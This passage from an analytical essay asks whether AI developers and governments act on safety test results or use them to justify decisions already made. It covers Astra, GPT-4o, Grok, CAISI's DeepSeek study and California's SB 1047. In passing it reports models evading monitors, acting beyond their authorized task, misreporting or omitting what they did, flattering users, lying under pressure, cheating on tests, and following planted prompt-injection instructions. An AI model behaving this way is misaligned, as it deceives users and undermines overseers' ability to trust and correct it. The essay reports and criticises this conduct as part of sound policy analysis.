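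OpenAI released Astra anyway. It reasoned that the model had evaded monitors mainly when researchers told it to, and that it broke safety rules less often than Sol overall. The argument is reasonable, but OpenAI made it after seeing the results. Its framework has a rule for hacking ability but no threshold at which a loss of monitorability blocks a release. Within four weeks, a bad result on hacking ability led to a pause and new safeguards, while a bad result on monitoring led to a warning in the system card and more research.

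Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that has criticized OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control, argues that the company did not fully follow even that rule. OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model became Critical but had not done so. The group considers the measures for Astra improvised because OpenAI had no existing standard to apply.

OpenAI specified safeguards in its August announcements and paused the riskiest work until they were in place, so it wrote the standard for resuming after it had the result and while it had a model waiting for release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported during the pause that the company still intended to release Astra eventually.

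I would separate OpenAI's decision to slow down from its decision to release Astra. The decision to slow down fits the signs of instrumental use well, because OpenAI had written its rule 16 months earlier, the result was bad, and new restrictions followed within a day. The decision to release is harder to judge. The test changed when and on what terms OpenAI released Astra, but there is little sign that it ever put the release in doubt.

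### Two decisions from 2025

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models had. Its framework required these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in previous models but said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that Opus 4 had the ability. In one trial, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet.

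The new protections included classifiers that block dangerous answers about such weapons, and limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, which make the weights harder to steal. On the same day, Anthropic launched a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older protections because its results did not warrant more. This is a rare and useful comparison because the same company released both models under the same policy, and the one with the more worrying results got stricter protections.

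About a week before the launch, however, Anthropic changed the policy so that the required security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. The rule was therefore not entirely fixed before the company knew what it would need. This makes the evidence of instrumental use weaker for security than for the classifiers, where Opus 4 shows the signs of such use about as clearly as any public case does.

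The delay of OpenAI's open-weight model is much harder to interpret. In July 2025 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, postponed the launch, which was due the following week. He said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests before a release it could not undo.

Refusals offer little protection in an open-weight model like this one, because anyone with the weights can train them away. OpenAI's framework already called for testers to retrain a model themselves if they expected attackers to be able to. The company's researchers therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They trained one version to answer biological questions with the help of web browsing, and another to solve hacking exercises. Neither reached the High threshold. Both did worse than o3, which OpenAI already sold and rated below High, though the biology version was slightly ahead of other open-weight models.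 OpenAI released the model on 5 August and said the results had contributed to its decision.

The test result may have decided this release. The test was well suited to the decision because it imitated what an attacker could do after release, and OpenAI had set the threshold beforehand. But the model did not reach High, so a company that had already decided to launch would have done the same thing. The delay doesn't settle the matter either, because it came before the result. To judge the case, we would need to know what OpenAI would have done if the model had reached High.

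### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October as planned. In a statement reported in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized task and for telling users what it had done.

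The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, that in tests the model sometimes went ahead with a project without asking permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also misreported which actions it had taken. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* adds that the model was more deceptive than the version already on sale.

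These tests measured behaviour, and the framework's thresholds for dangerous abilities played no part in the decision. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and making it persistent enough to finish hard tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models. It was also better at writing and at long tasks, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). OpenAI therefore does not seem to have been quietly dropping a model that performed poorly.

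This is the closest thing in the public record to a test result that stopped a finished model. OpenAI got a bad result before the launch and gave up a release it had planned for the following month. Jain said OpenAI has an "extremely high bar" for alignment, but the statement included neither the score the model had to reach nor the score it got, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI had set the bar in advance.

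OpenAI launched its next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This seems similar to one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra from being released. The fault may have been much milder in the newer model, or OpenAI may have relaxed its standard. We would need both models' scores on the same tests to know which.

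OpenAI had another motive, because looking careful could have helped it at the time. It was under criticism for a series of incidents with its agents, and CBS News noted that executives from the leading AI companies were due to meet President Trump the next day. But OpenAI could also have gained from launching a better model, and on balance I think the test results are the most likely reason for the decision.

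### Delays without a published result

Some evidence comes from people describing decisions whose details are secret. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". In the testimony, which Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter added that on many other occasions the committee had delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review. He said management did not resist.

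A witness in court has more reason to be accurate than a company writing its own announcement. The testimony also shows that the committee has used its powers, which we could not learn from the framework alone. But Kolter, as quoted, does not identify the models or say what prompted the requests. The committee might have seen an alarming score or found a report incomplete. If a report was incomplete, the request would show that the committee wanted to see test results before it agreed to a release, but not how it responds to bad ones.

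Anthropic's latest restrictions are public but raise a similar difficulty. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which argues that the danger from AI depends partly on whether developers are willing to hold a model back "when something looks wrong". The company had stopped general releases of new frontier models until it became better at flagging misuse. It had also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei would extend the delay if the company was not satisfied by January, and that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

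The hold on releases is plausibly linked to testing, since a company learns how well its filters catch misuse by trying to get misuse past them. But Amodei did not attribute the hold to a particular result or say what level of performance would end it. In the essay, he also asked Congress to regulate the pace of AI development, and Anthropic's own restraint makes that request more persuasive. The hold could be a direct response to poor safeguard tests, a general precaution, or partly an attempt to set a political example. We can't tell which until Anthropic publishes how its filters performed before and after.

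### Can companies' own accounts be trusted?

Most of these cases are public because a company chose to announce them. Suppose a developer gets bad results on ten models, holds back two, and launches the other eight with an explanation of why the results are less serious than they look. If it publicizes the two and says little about the eight, its public record will look the same as that of a developer that got only two bad results and held back both models.

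OpenAI has promised to publish the scope of its testing, the results and its reasons for going ahead with each major release. Its employees can also ask for a summary of the results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. But the company may redact what it publishes, and the public promise covers only models it deploys. It need not publish a system card for a model it cancels, so the public may learn least about tests that lead to a cancellation.

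Selective reporting can also hide cases in which a developer held back a release. Kolter described the two formal delays in court, and a developer may have ordinary commercial reasons not to announce that a product is late. The true rate at which companies act on bad results could therefore be higher or lower than the public cases suggest.

Defenders of the companies can reply that a cancelled launch is stronger evidence than a written commitment to safety, because a developer loses money and time when it holds back a product that customers would buy. Amodei makes this argument about Anthropic, which he says has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points. Mowshowitz, who quotes the passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost. But he thinks that at other times it does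 not, and that sometimes circumstances leave it little choice.

The reply is strongest where the developer lost a lot, and the losses varied. OpenAI said that its new security rules had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it released Astra less than four weeks after the first finding. GPT-6.1 Astra was a finished model, but InfoCity reports that OpenAI planned to reuse its base for further training. Customers had a successor by November. OpenAI also sold a smaller model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists the next version at the same prices. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI several weeks of sales of its best model rather than the whole investment. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

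A costly delay shows that a company had a serious reason to wait, but that reason may have been fear of a lawsuit or a new law, or a lack of computing power to serve the model. To treat the delay as good evidence that a test result mattered, we also need to know the result and see that the company responded to it. We have this information for Claude Opus 4 and Astra, and in outline for GPT-6.1 Astra.

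The outside testing groups that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026 could supply some of the missing information. According to ITPro, METR is to examine alignment and monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI says public reports will follow. If those reports include bad results on models that OpenAI later released, outsiders can see how the company responded to findings it did not choose to announce.

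## The view that test results justify decisions already made

Critics of AI companies think executives usually choose a launch date first, for commercial reasons, contrary to the order in the safety frameworks. In their account, testers get whatever time remains before the launch, and the company then presents the test results in a system card as its grounds for release. This would be political use in Weiss's sense.

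Critics argue that no result the testers were likely to get would have stopped the launch. This can be true even if the testers work honestly and every number in the system card is correct.

The best evidence for this view would be internal documents, such as ones showing that leaders set a launch date before testing and had no plan for bad results. Outsiders rarely see such documents and have to look for other signs. A company might cut testing time while keeping the launch date or, when evidence conflicts, act on the part that favours a launch. It might reveal how much risk it accepts only after it has seen the test results, or announce a reassuring conclusion that its own results don't support.

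All of these can have innocent explanations. A company that has tested several earlier versions of a model may reasonably expect the final one to pass, and set a release date before testing is finished. The early date matters less than whether the company would postpone the release if the final tests found a serious problem.

### Testing to a fixed date

In 2024 OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, and testers squeezed the evaluations for catastrophic risk into a single week. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post investigation carried by the Sun Journal, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the testing had begun. One of the Post's three anonymous sources complained that the company had planned the party without knowing whether the model was safe.

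A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, replied that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though it was "not the best way to do it". The team had rehearsed and had human evaluators ready in several cities. It had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

The fallback counts against the strongest form of the criticism, because a bad result could have changed which model the public got. But OpenAI planned to launch one of the two versions either way, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. The tests therefore had little chance of influencing whether OpenAI launched a model in May.

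A similar complaint followed in April 2025, when OpenAI was preparing its o3 model. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarizes a Financial Times report in which eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days for their evaluations. GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing. One tester, quoted by Windows Central, said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important."

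OpenAI was also criticized for its choice of which models to test. The company had promised to check whether extra training could make its models more dangerous, but reportedly did so only with older, weaker ones. Testers also sometimes examined "checkpoints", which are unfinished versions of a model. OpenAI responded that these were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

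The point about automation is partly right. Automated tests take only days, but red-teaming and uplift studies can take weeks. A company that gives its testers less than a week must do without the longer studies or rely on ones it ran on an earlier version. This limits what the company can learn before release, but it doesn't show how the company would have responded to a bad result.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

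OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a detailed account of a launch the company came to regret. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

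OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran safety tests and automated tests of the model's abilities and conversation. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test to measure how they reacted.

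The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. But some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' misgivings, but launched it because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday 27 April, the company knew something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI later said the launch was "the wrong call".

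Much of this case supports the critics. OpenAI had evidence for and against launching the update, and acted on the evidence in favour. That evidence was also poorly suited to detecting flattery, since a flattering model should do well on tests of whether users like it. At the time, the safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination mainly to track progress, so a bad result on either would have been unlikely to stop the update.

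Even so, this isn't a clear case of political use. OpenAI says the decision was still open when the results came in. The company might well have held the update back if users had disliked it. The testers' objections were vague, and the quantitative results were good. OpenAI seems to have used a result instrumentally but relied on the wrong one, which also suited its commercial interests. However, OpenAI gave this account after a public embarrassment, and admitting a misjudgement is easier than admitting that the decision had already been made.

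OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was testers' impressions and A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some models early. The rules were meant to lead to decisions like the one in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour.

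### Late and missing system cards

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its term for a system card. The product's head said this was because Google considered the release "experimental", according to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. Google was also advertising the model as its most capable yet. Nolan and Kahn (2025) point out in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish safety reports for major releases that went beyond the state of the art.

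Google published its six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) three weeks after releasing the model. In the card, the company promised a detailed technical report once the model was generally available, and a longer report followed in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by UK AISI (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). But Google told Time magazine that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the March release, so the institute's tests could not have informed that release, though Google's own tests could have.

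xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card at all. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at its rival Anthropic, called this "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, answered that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

xAI published the results in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, Grok 4 scored up to 47%, against 38% for human experts. On a virology test it scored between 60% and 71%, against 22% for experts. xAI said these abilities were why it had deployed filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons. The card covers the versions available in August, so it doesn't show whether the filters were already in place in July.

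xAI also reported that Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions in MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The company's safety framework accepts any rate below 50%. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes that xAI published this framework and its first model card at about the same time. The public therefore learned that 50% was the limit when it learned that the model had scored 43%, more than a month after the launch. xAI may have settled on the limit earlier, but outsiders have no way to tell whether it constrained the release.

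The company, by then called SpaceXAI, was late again in publishing documents for a new model, Grok 4.5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch on 8 July 2026, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July. In between, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the company might have broken California law by not publishing the documents. The card's stated "primary purpose" is to describe the model's capabilities and where it is most useful. Its biology section describes the model's knowledge as "sub-threshold" but doesn't state what score would have crossed the threshold.

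The case of GPT-5.2 Pro was less serious than it first looked. OpenAI released the model in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro the following March, both without their own system cards. Parv Mahajan and a co-author pointed this out in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*. They noticed after accidentally spending $6,000 testing GPT-5.2 Pro on biology instead of the cheaper GPT-5.2 Thinking. The Pro version did noticeably better.

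Mahajan and the co-author later added a correction. GPT-5.4 Pro is probably the Thinking model with extra software that has it work through a problem several times and selects the best answer. OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and it had handled Pro versions this way since at least o3-pro. The two still think OpenAI should report results for the stronger system. There is some precedent, because OpenAI ran its biology tests on the Pro version of GPT-5, reasoning that the ordinary version was already close to the High threshold.

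Late system cards are weaker evidence of political use than they may seem. A company that wanted to use test results to justify a launch would want to publish them on launch day, when people were asking whether the model was safe. Google and xAI launched models without publishing results that day, which suggests they didn't feel much need to justify themselves. The delays matter more for Weiss's condition that all sides have access to the findings. For several weeks, the companies could say they had tested their models, while critics had no published results to check.

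### Do the published results support the conclusions?

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, concluded that recent evaluation reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly did not support the companies' claims (*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*). He checked whether the companies explained why their results meant that a model was not too dangerous, including what result would have changed their minds. He also checked whether the testers had drawn out the model's best performance.

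OpenAI, for example, concluded that o3 was "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats but could not yet do so. On three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, the model matched or beat human experts. On the fourth, it scored so high that the test could barely measure further progress. Stein-Perlman thought these scores suggested that o3 might well be dangerous, and OpenAI didn't explain why it had concluded otherwise.

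Google DeepMind ruled out the equivalent danger for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It published scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them to human performance, and mentioned more open-ended testing by experts without giving details. Anthropic gave figures for Claude Opus 4's performance on some of its hacking challenges, but for three simulated networks it said only that the model did "generally" better than an earlier one, which had already succeeded in two of the three.

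He also found signs that companies were underestimating their models. The table gives three cases in which a different method produced a much higher score.

| Test | Developer's score | Score with another method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta, a hacking test | 5% | 100%, when other researchers let the model use tools and reason step by step |
| Google DeepMind, AI research tasks | about 0.15 | about 0.72, when DeepMind allowed the model several attempts |
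| Anthropic, AI research tasks with Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.21 | 0.51, when METR, an outside evaluator, ran them |

Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman described his examples of weak testing as cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic study. The examples show that large underestimates happen, but not how often they happen.

When a company's conclusion doesn't follow from its published results, the company may have reached it for other reasons. It may also have had good reasons but explained them badly, or kept them secret because they would help someone build a weapon. Stein-Perlman's examination can't show which explanation is right. He thought that fixing the poor explanations "should be easy", since companies only have to write down how they interpret their results and what would change their minds.

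Stein-Perlman's criticism also applies to one of the better examples of instrumental use, Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4 under weaker protections than Opus 4. He says Anthropic mostly didn't explain what its test thresholds meant or which tests its decision depended on. Outsiders can see that the more capable model got more protection, but they can't check whether the test results justified the difference.

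Other researchers have found similar gaps. *Audit Cards* (2025) reports that most evaluation reports omit the auditors' conflicts of interest and level of access to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent reports with a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, and recommends that developers be more transparent where reporting is still limited.

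### Alarming results as advertising

Some critics suspect companies of playing up bad results as well as playing them down. Anton Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that when evaluators find that a model could help with a cyberattack, customers and investors also learn that the model is very capable. A company that says it is close to human-level AI benefits when evaluators find that its model can scheme and plan.

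Developers can encourage such findings by choosing which evaluators get access and which results to feature in a system card. Journalists and social media users then spread them. Leicht thinks a model that misbehaves in 1% of tests makes almost as good a headline as one that misbehaves in 50%. He worries that people will come to see evaluations as part of the companies' publicity and stop trusting them as a basis for policy.

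*Against credulous AI hype* makes the more specific accusation that Anthropic publicized claims about an unreleased model to build excitement before its planned share offering. This is hard to test because a company sincerely worried about its model might have published the same claims.

The argument challenges the idea that an alarming announcement proves good faith, but it applies much better to some results than to others. A high score on a hacking test may attract customers who need to secure their software. A model is unlikely to attract customers by lying on 43% of questions, or by cheating more than any other public model METR has assessed, as METR said of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Alarming capabilities can also cost a company money. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, the US government asked Anthropic in 2026 to restrict access to two of its models because of their hacking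 abilities.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

Governments can use evaluations politically too. In July 2025 President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to evaluate frontier models from China. On 30 September CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private, which it had built with universities and other agencies.

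NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking. It also reports that one American model did about as well as DeepSeek's best while costing 35% less to use.

The largest differences were in security. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow instructions that an attacker had planted to divert them from their task. In simulations, these agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives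 as the American models did.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the report as a victory. He said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) drew attention to the report's description of Chinese models as "adversary AI".

Lutnick's conclusion goes well beyond what the tests support. CAISI examined three models from one Chinese company, which isn't enough to show that foreign AI in general is dangerous. The lower performance scores aren't evidence of danger either, since a weak model may be safe to use. The security results are much better support for a warning about DeepSeek, and the gap between 94% and 8% is too large to attribute to how the results were presented.

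It is also hard to think of a result that would have undermined the administration's position. If DeepSeek had matched the American models, officials could have said that China was catching up and the United States had to move faster. We would expect this pattern from political use, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong. A business choosing a model could reasonably use the same findings instrumentally, by avoiding DeepSeek because its agents are easy to hijack.

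### Findings against a company's interest

Defenders of the companies can point to many published results that make a launch harder to justify. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute compiled what eight developers had disclosed about their tests. OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology and chemistry, which meant stronger safeguards. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks. A company that used its results only to defend its launches would have little reason to publish these, though it might do so to advertise how capable its models are.

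The institute also found that some developers had published almost nothing. It found no mention of tests for dangerous capabilities for DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Stein-Perlman could criticize OpenAI's conclusions about o3 because OpenAI had published the scores that seemed to contradict them. If critics treat every system card as mere justification, companies may decide that publishing less would attract less criticism.

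Developers can also delay a launch after seeing test results. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI announced it was delaying Astra's release after preliminary hacking results in August 2026. In 2024, the company had been willing to change which version of GPT-4o it released, but apparently not the release date.

A single test result can both inform a release decision and justify it. UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 before its general release in July 2026 and within hours found universal jailbreaks, which in this case worked on a wide range of hacking requests. OpenAI says it dealt with them before the public launch. If so, the finding changed the product. It also helped OpenAI defend the release, because the company could say that government experts had attacked the safeguards and that it had fixed the weaknesses they found.

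Critics can accept all this and still ask whether OpenAI had already decided to launch on that day, even if the repairs failed. To rule that out, we would need to know whether anyone retested the repaired safeguards, and whether OpenAI was prepared to delay the launch if they failed.

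## The view that testing postpones decisions

In Weiss's tactical model, officials and companies can use tests to delay a decision as soon as the tests are under way. This differs from using tests to justify a launch, which requires a result the company can quote. An official under pressure to regulate AI can fund a testing institute or commission a report, and a company under the same pressure can offer its models for evaluation. Both can then say it would be premature to act before the results arrive.

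Testing can postpone decisions even when everyone acts in good faith. Asking for more evaluation is easy and offends almost nobody. As Leicht notes, evaluations seem scientifically neutral, are acceptable to every political camp in the AI debate, and burden the industry little while the requirements stay light. A binding rule, by contrast, meets opposition immediately. There is also always a reason to test again, because last year's results describe models that few people still use, and a finding of "cannot rule out" invites further study. Even if each request for more evidence is reasonable, the decision may never come.

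When a company delays a release to run more tests, the public doesn't face that model's risks in the meantime, but companies keep releasing models while a government delays a rule. Most accusations of stalling are therefore about governments, or about companies that urge governments to wait.

### The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy"

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models. That month, seventeen researchers published a short proposal, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence, and feared that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They wanted studies of marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already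 do with tools such as search engines.

In the meantime, the proposal called for governments to pursue more transparency from developers, tests that give early warning of dangerous abilities, and reports of harm after release. It also suggested that a registry of capable models might help. Its central idea was a blueprint matching possible conditions, such as a particular ability or a demonstrated harm, with candidate responses, much like Karnofsky's if-then commitments. But the blueprint was the last of four milestones, and the proposal gave no dates for any of them.

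Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that policy needs evidence but worry that a government that demands strong evidence before it acts may never get it. They call the four milestones "unworkably vague". The first, for example, requires a taxonomy of AI risks, and one arguably existed already. If nobody can tell when a milestone has been reached, anyone who wants a delay can say it hasn't.

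They also think the existing evidence makes AI seem safer than it is. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers focus more on harms that are easy to measure. An unprecedented disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record had helped engineers discount safety warnings.

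Casper and colleagues make their most pointed argument through historical comparison. They print three unattributed quotations and invite the reader to guess which one is about AI. In the first, a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965 opposed acting without "reasonably positive evidence". In the second, from 1990, the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. The third comes from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress criticized SB 1047 for its emphasis on hypothetical risks. Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen researchers behind the 2024 proposal had industry ties that it did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies.

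The comparison shows that a call for evidence can be a pretext, but not that people who call for evidence about AI have the same motive. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so demanding more proof meant ignoring strong evidence. Nobody had comparable evidence about AI catastrophes in 2024, so the same words may have fairly described what researchers knew. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based policy as one group.

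Their distinction between substantive and process rules is more useful for judging a delay. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, just as a food regulator might ban an ingredient. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, just as a regulator might require food companies to print nutrition labels. Thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone a process rule that would produce some of the missing evidence.

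Casper and colleagues list 15 policy objectives for gathering evidence about AI risks. Governments would set up institutes to study these risks and would protect whistleblowers. Developers would have to register their frontier models, assess the models' risks, let independent experts assess those risks too, and report serious incidents. A legislature could adopt all of these measures without first settling how dangerous AI is.

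In February 2025 they checked which of the 15 were in force in seven jurisdictions. The European Union had nine in full and five in part. Britain and the United States each had one, a government institute that studies AI. This is good evidence for the tactical view, because both governments had created a body to examine frontier models without requiring developers to submit anything to it.

The two sides agree more than their language suggests. Both want more testing, disclosure and incident reports, but they disagree about whether to wait for further study before making these compulsory. Casper and colleagues answer the objection about cost by saying that leading developers have already promised to do the most burdensome items, such as risk assessments. A harder objection is that process rules can also delay decisions. A legislature that requires companies to file reports can say it has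 acted on AI and leave the question of limits for another year.

### California's veto of SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers of large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, five days after Bommasani and colleagues published their proposal. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

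He also objected that the bill selected models by their cost and the amount of computation used to train them. He wrote that smaller models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He cited research under way at the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, and in state agencies. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), he enlisted the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, one of the seventeen, and other experts to help with the analysis he wanted.

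Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, rejected any suggestion that it lacked empirical support. In a California State Senate press release, he complained that the message both described the risks as urgent and called for caution.

Much of this looks tactical. Newsom cited unfinished studies as a reason not to sign the bill, but he did not say what finding would lead him to sign a similar one. He also did not control some of the research he cited. Within four months the country had a new president, and Casper and colleagues were wondering whether the federal institute would survive.

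His objection to size thresholds is a better reason for a veto because it concerns the bill's design and doesn't depend on what the studies found. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds as perhaps the only workable measure until governments can evaluate models well themselves. They argue that if a threshold for a process rule is slightly wrong, a few companies do unnecessary paperwork. This defence covers only SB 1047's process rules. The bill would also have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

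The working group published a draft of its analysis in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) describes the final version as a set of principles for "evidence-based" legislation. The report itself, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), lists several of the seventeen researchers among its contributors. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law about transparency.

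California's governor was probably not trying only to avoid the subject, since he commissioned a report due before the next session ended and signed a law soon afterward. The veto may still have done some harm, because the state went without a law for a year and then got a weaker one. Whether the weaker law was an improvement depends on how one judges the provisions it left out, and the report could inform that judgement but not settle it.

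### The American decision to monitor open-weight models

The federal government faced a similar choice about open-weight models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to study their risks and benefits. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce agency, concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the models, evaluate it against indicators of risk, and be prepared to restrict access if the danger grew.

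On paper this was a better plan for waiting than Newsom's, because it connected the evidence to a possible action. Because the most capable models were usually closed, testing them could also warn the government before an open model reached the same level. But the agency left the thresholds for later and set no date for a decision.

The plan lasted less than six months in its original setting because President Trump overturned Biden's order in January 2025, as Casper and colleagues note. That July, his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged developers to publish open-weight models. Federal testing continued, and CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's open-weight models that September. But the change of president, rather than any test result, led to the main decision on open weights.

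It is hard to call the original recommendation a stall, since the agency could not have known that its plan would lose its sponsor. But the case shows that people can abandon a promise to act on later evidence when they no longer want to keep it. Delay also matters more than usual with open weights, because a restriction imposed a month after publication can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

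### Britain's postponed AI bill

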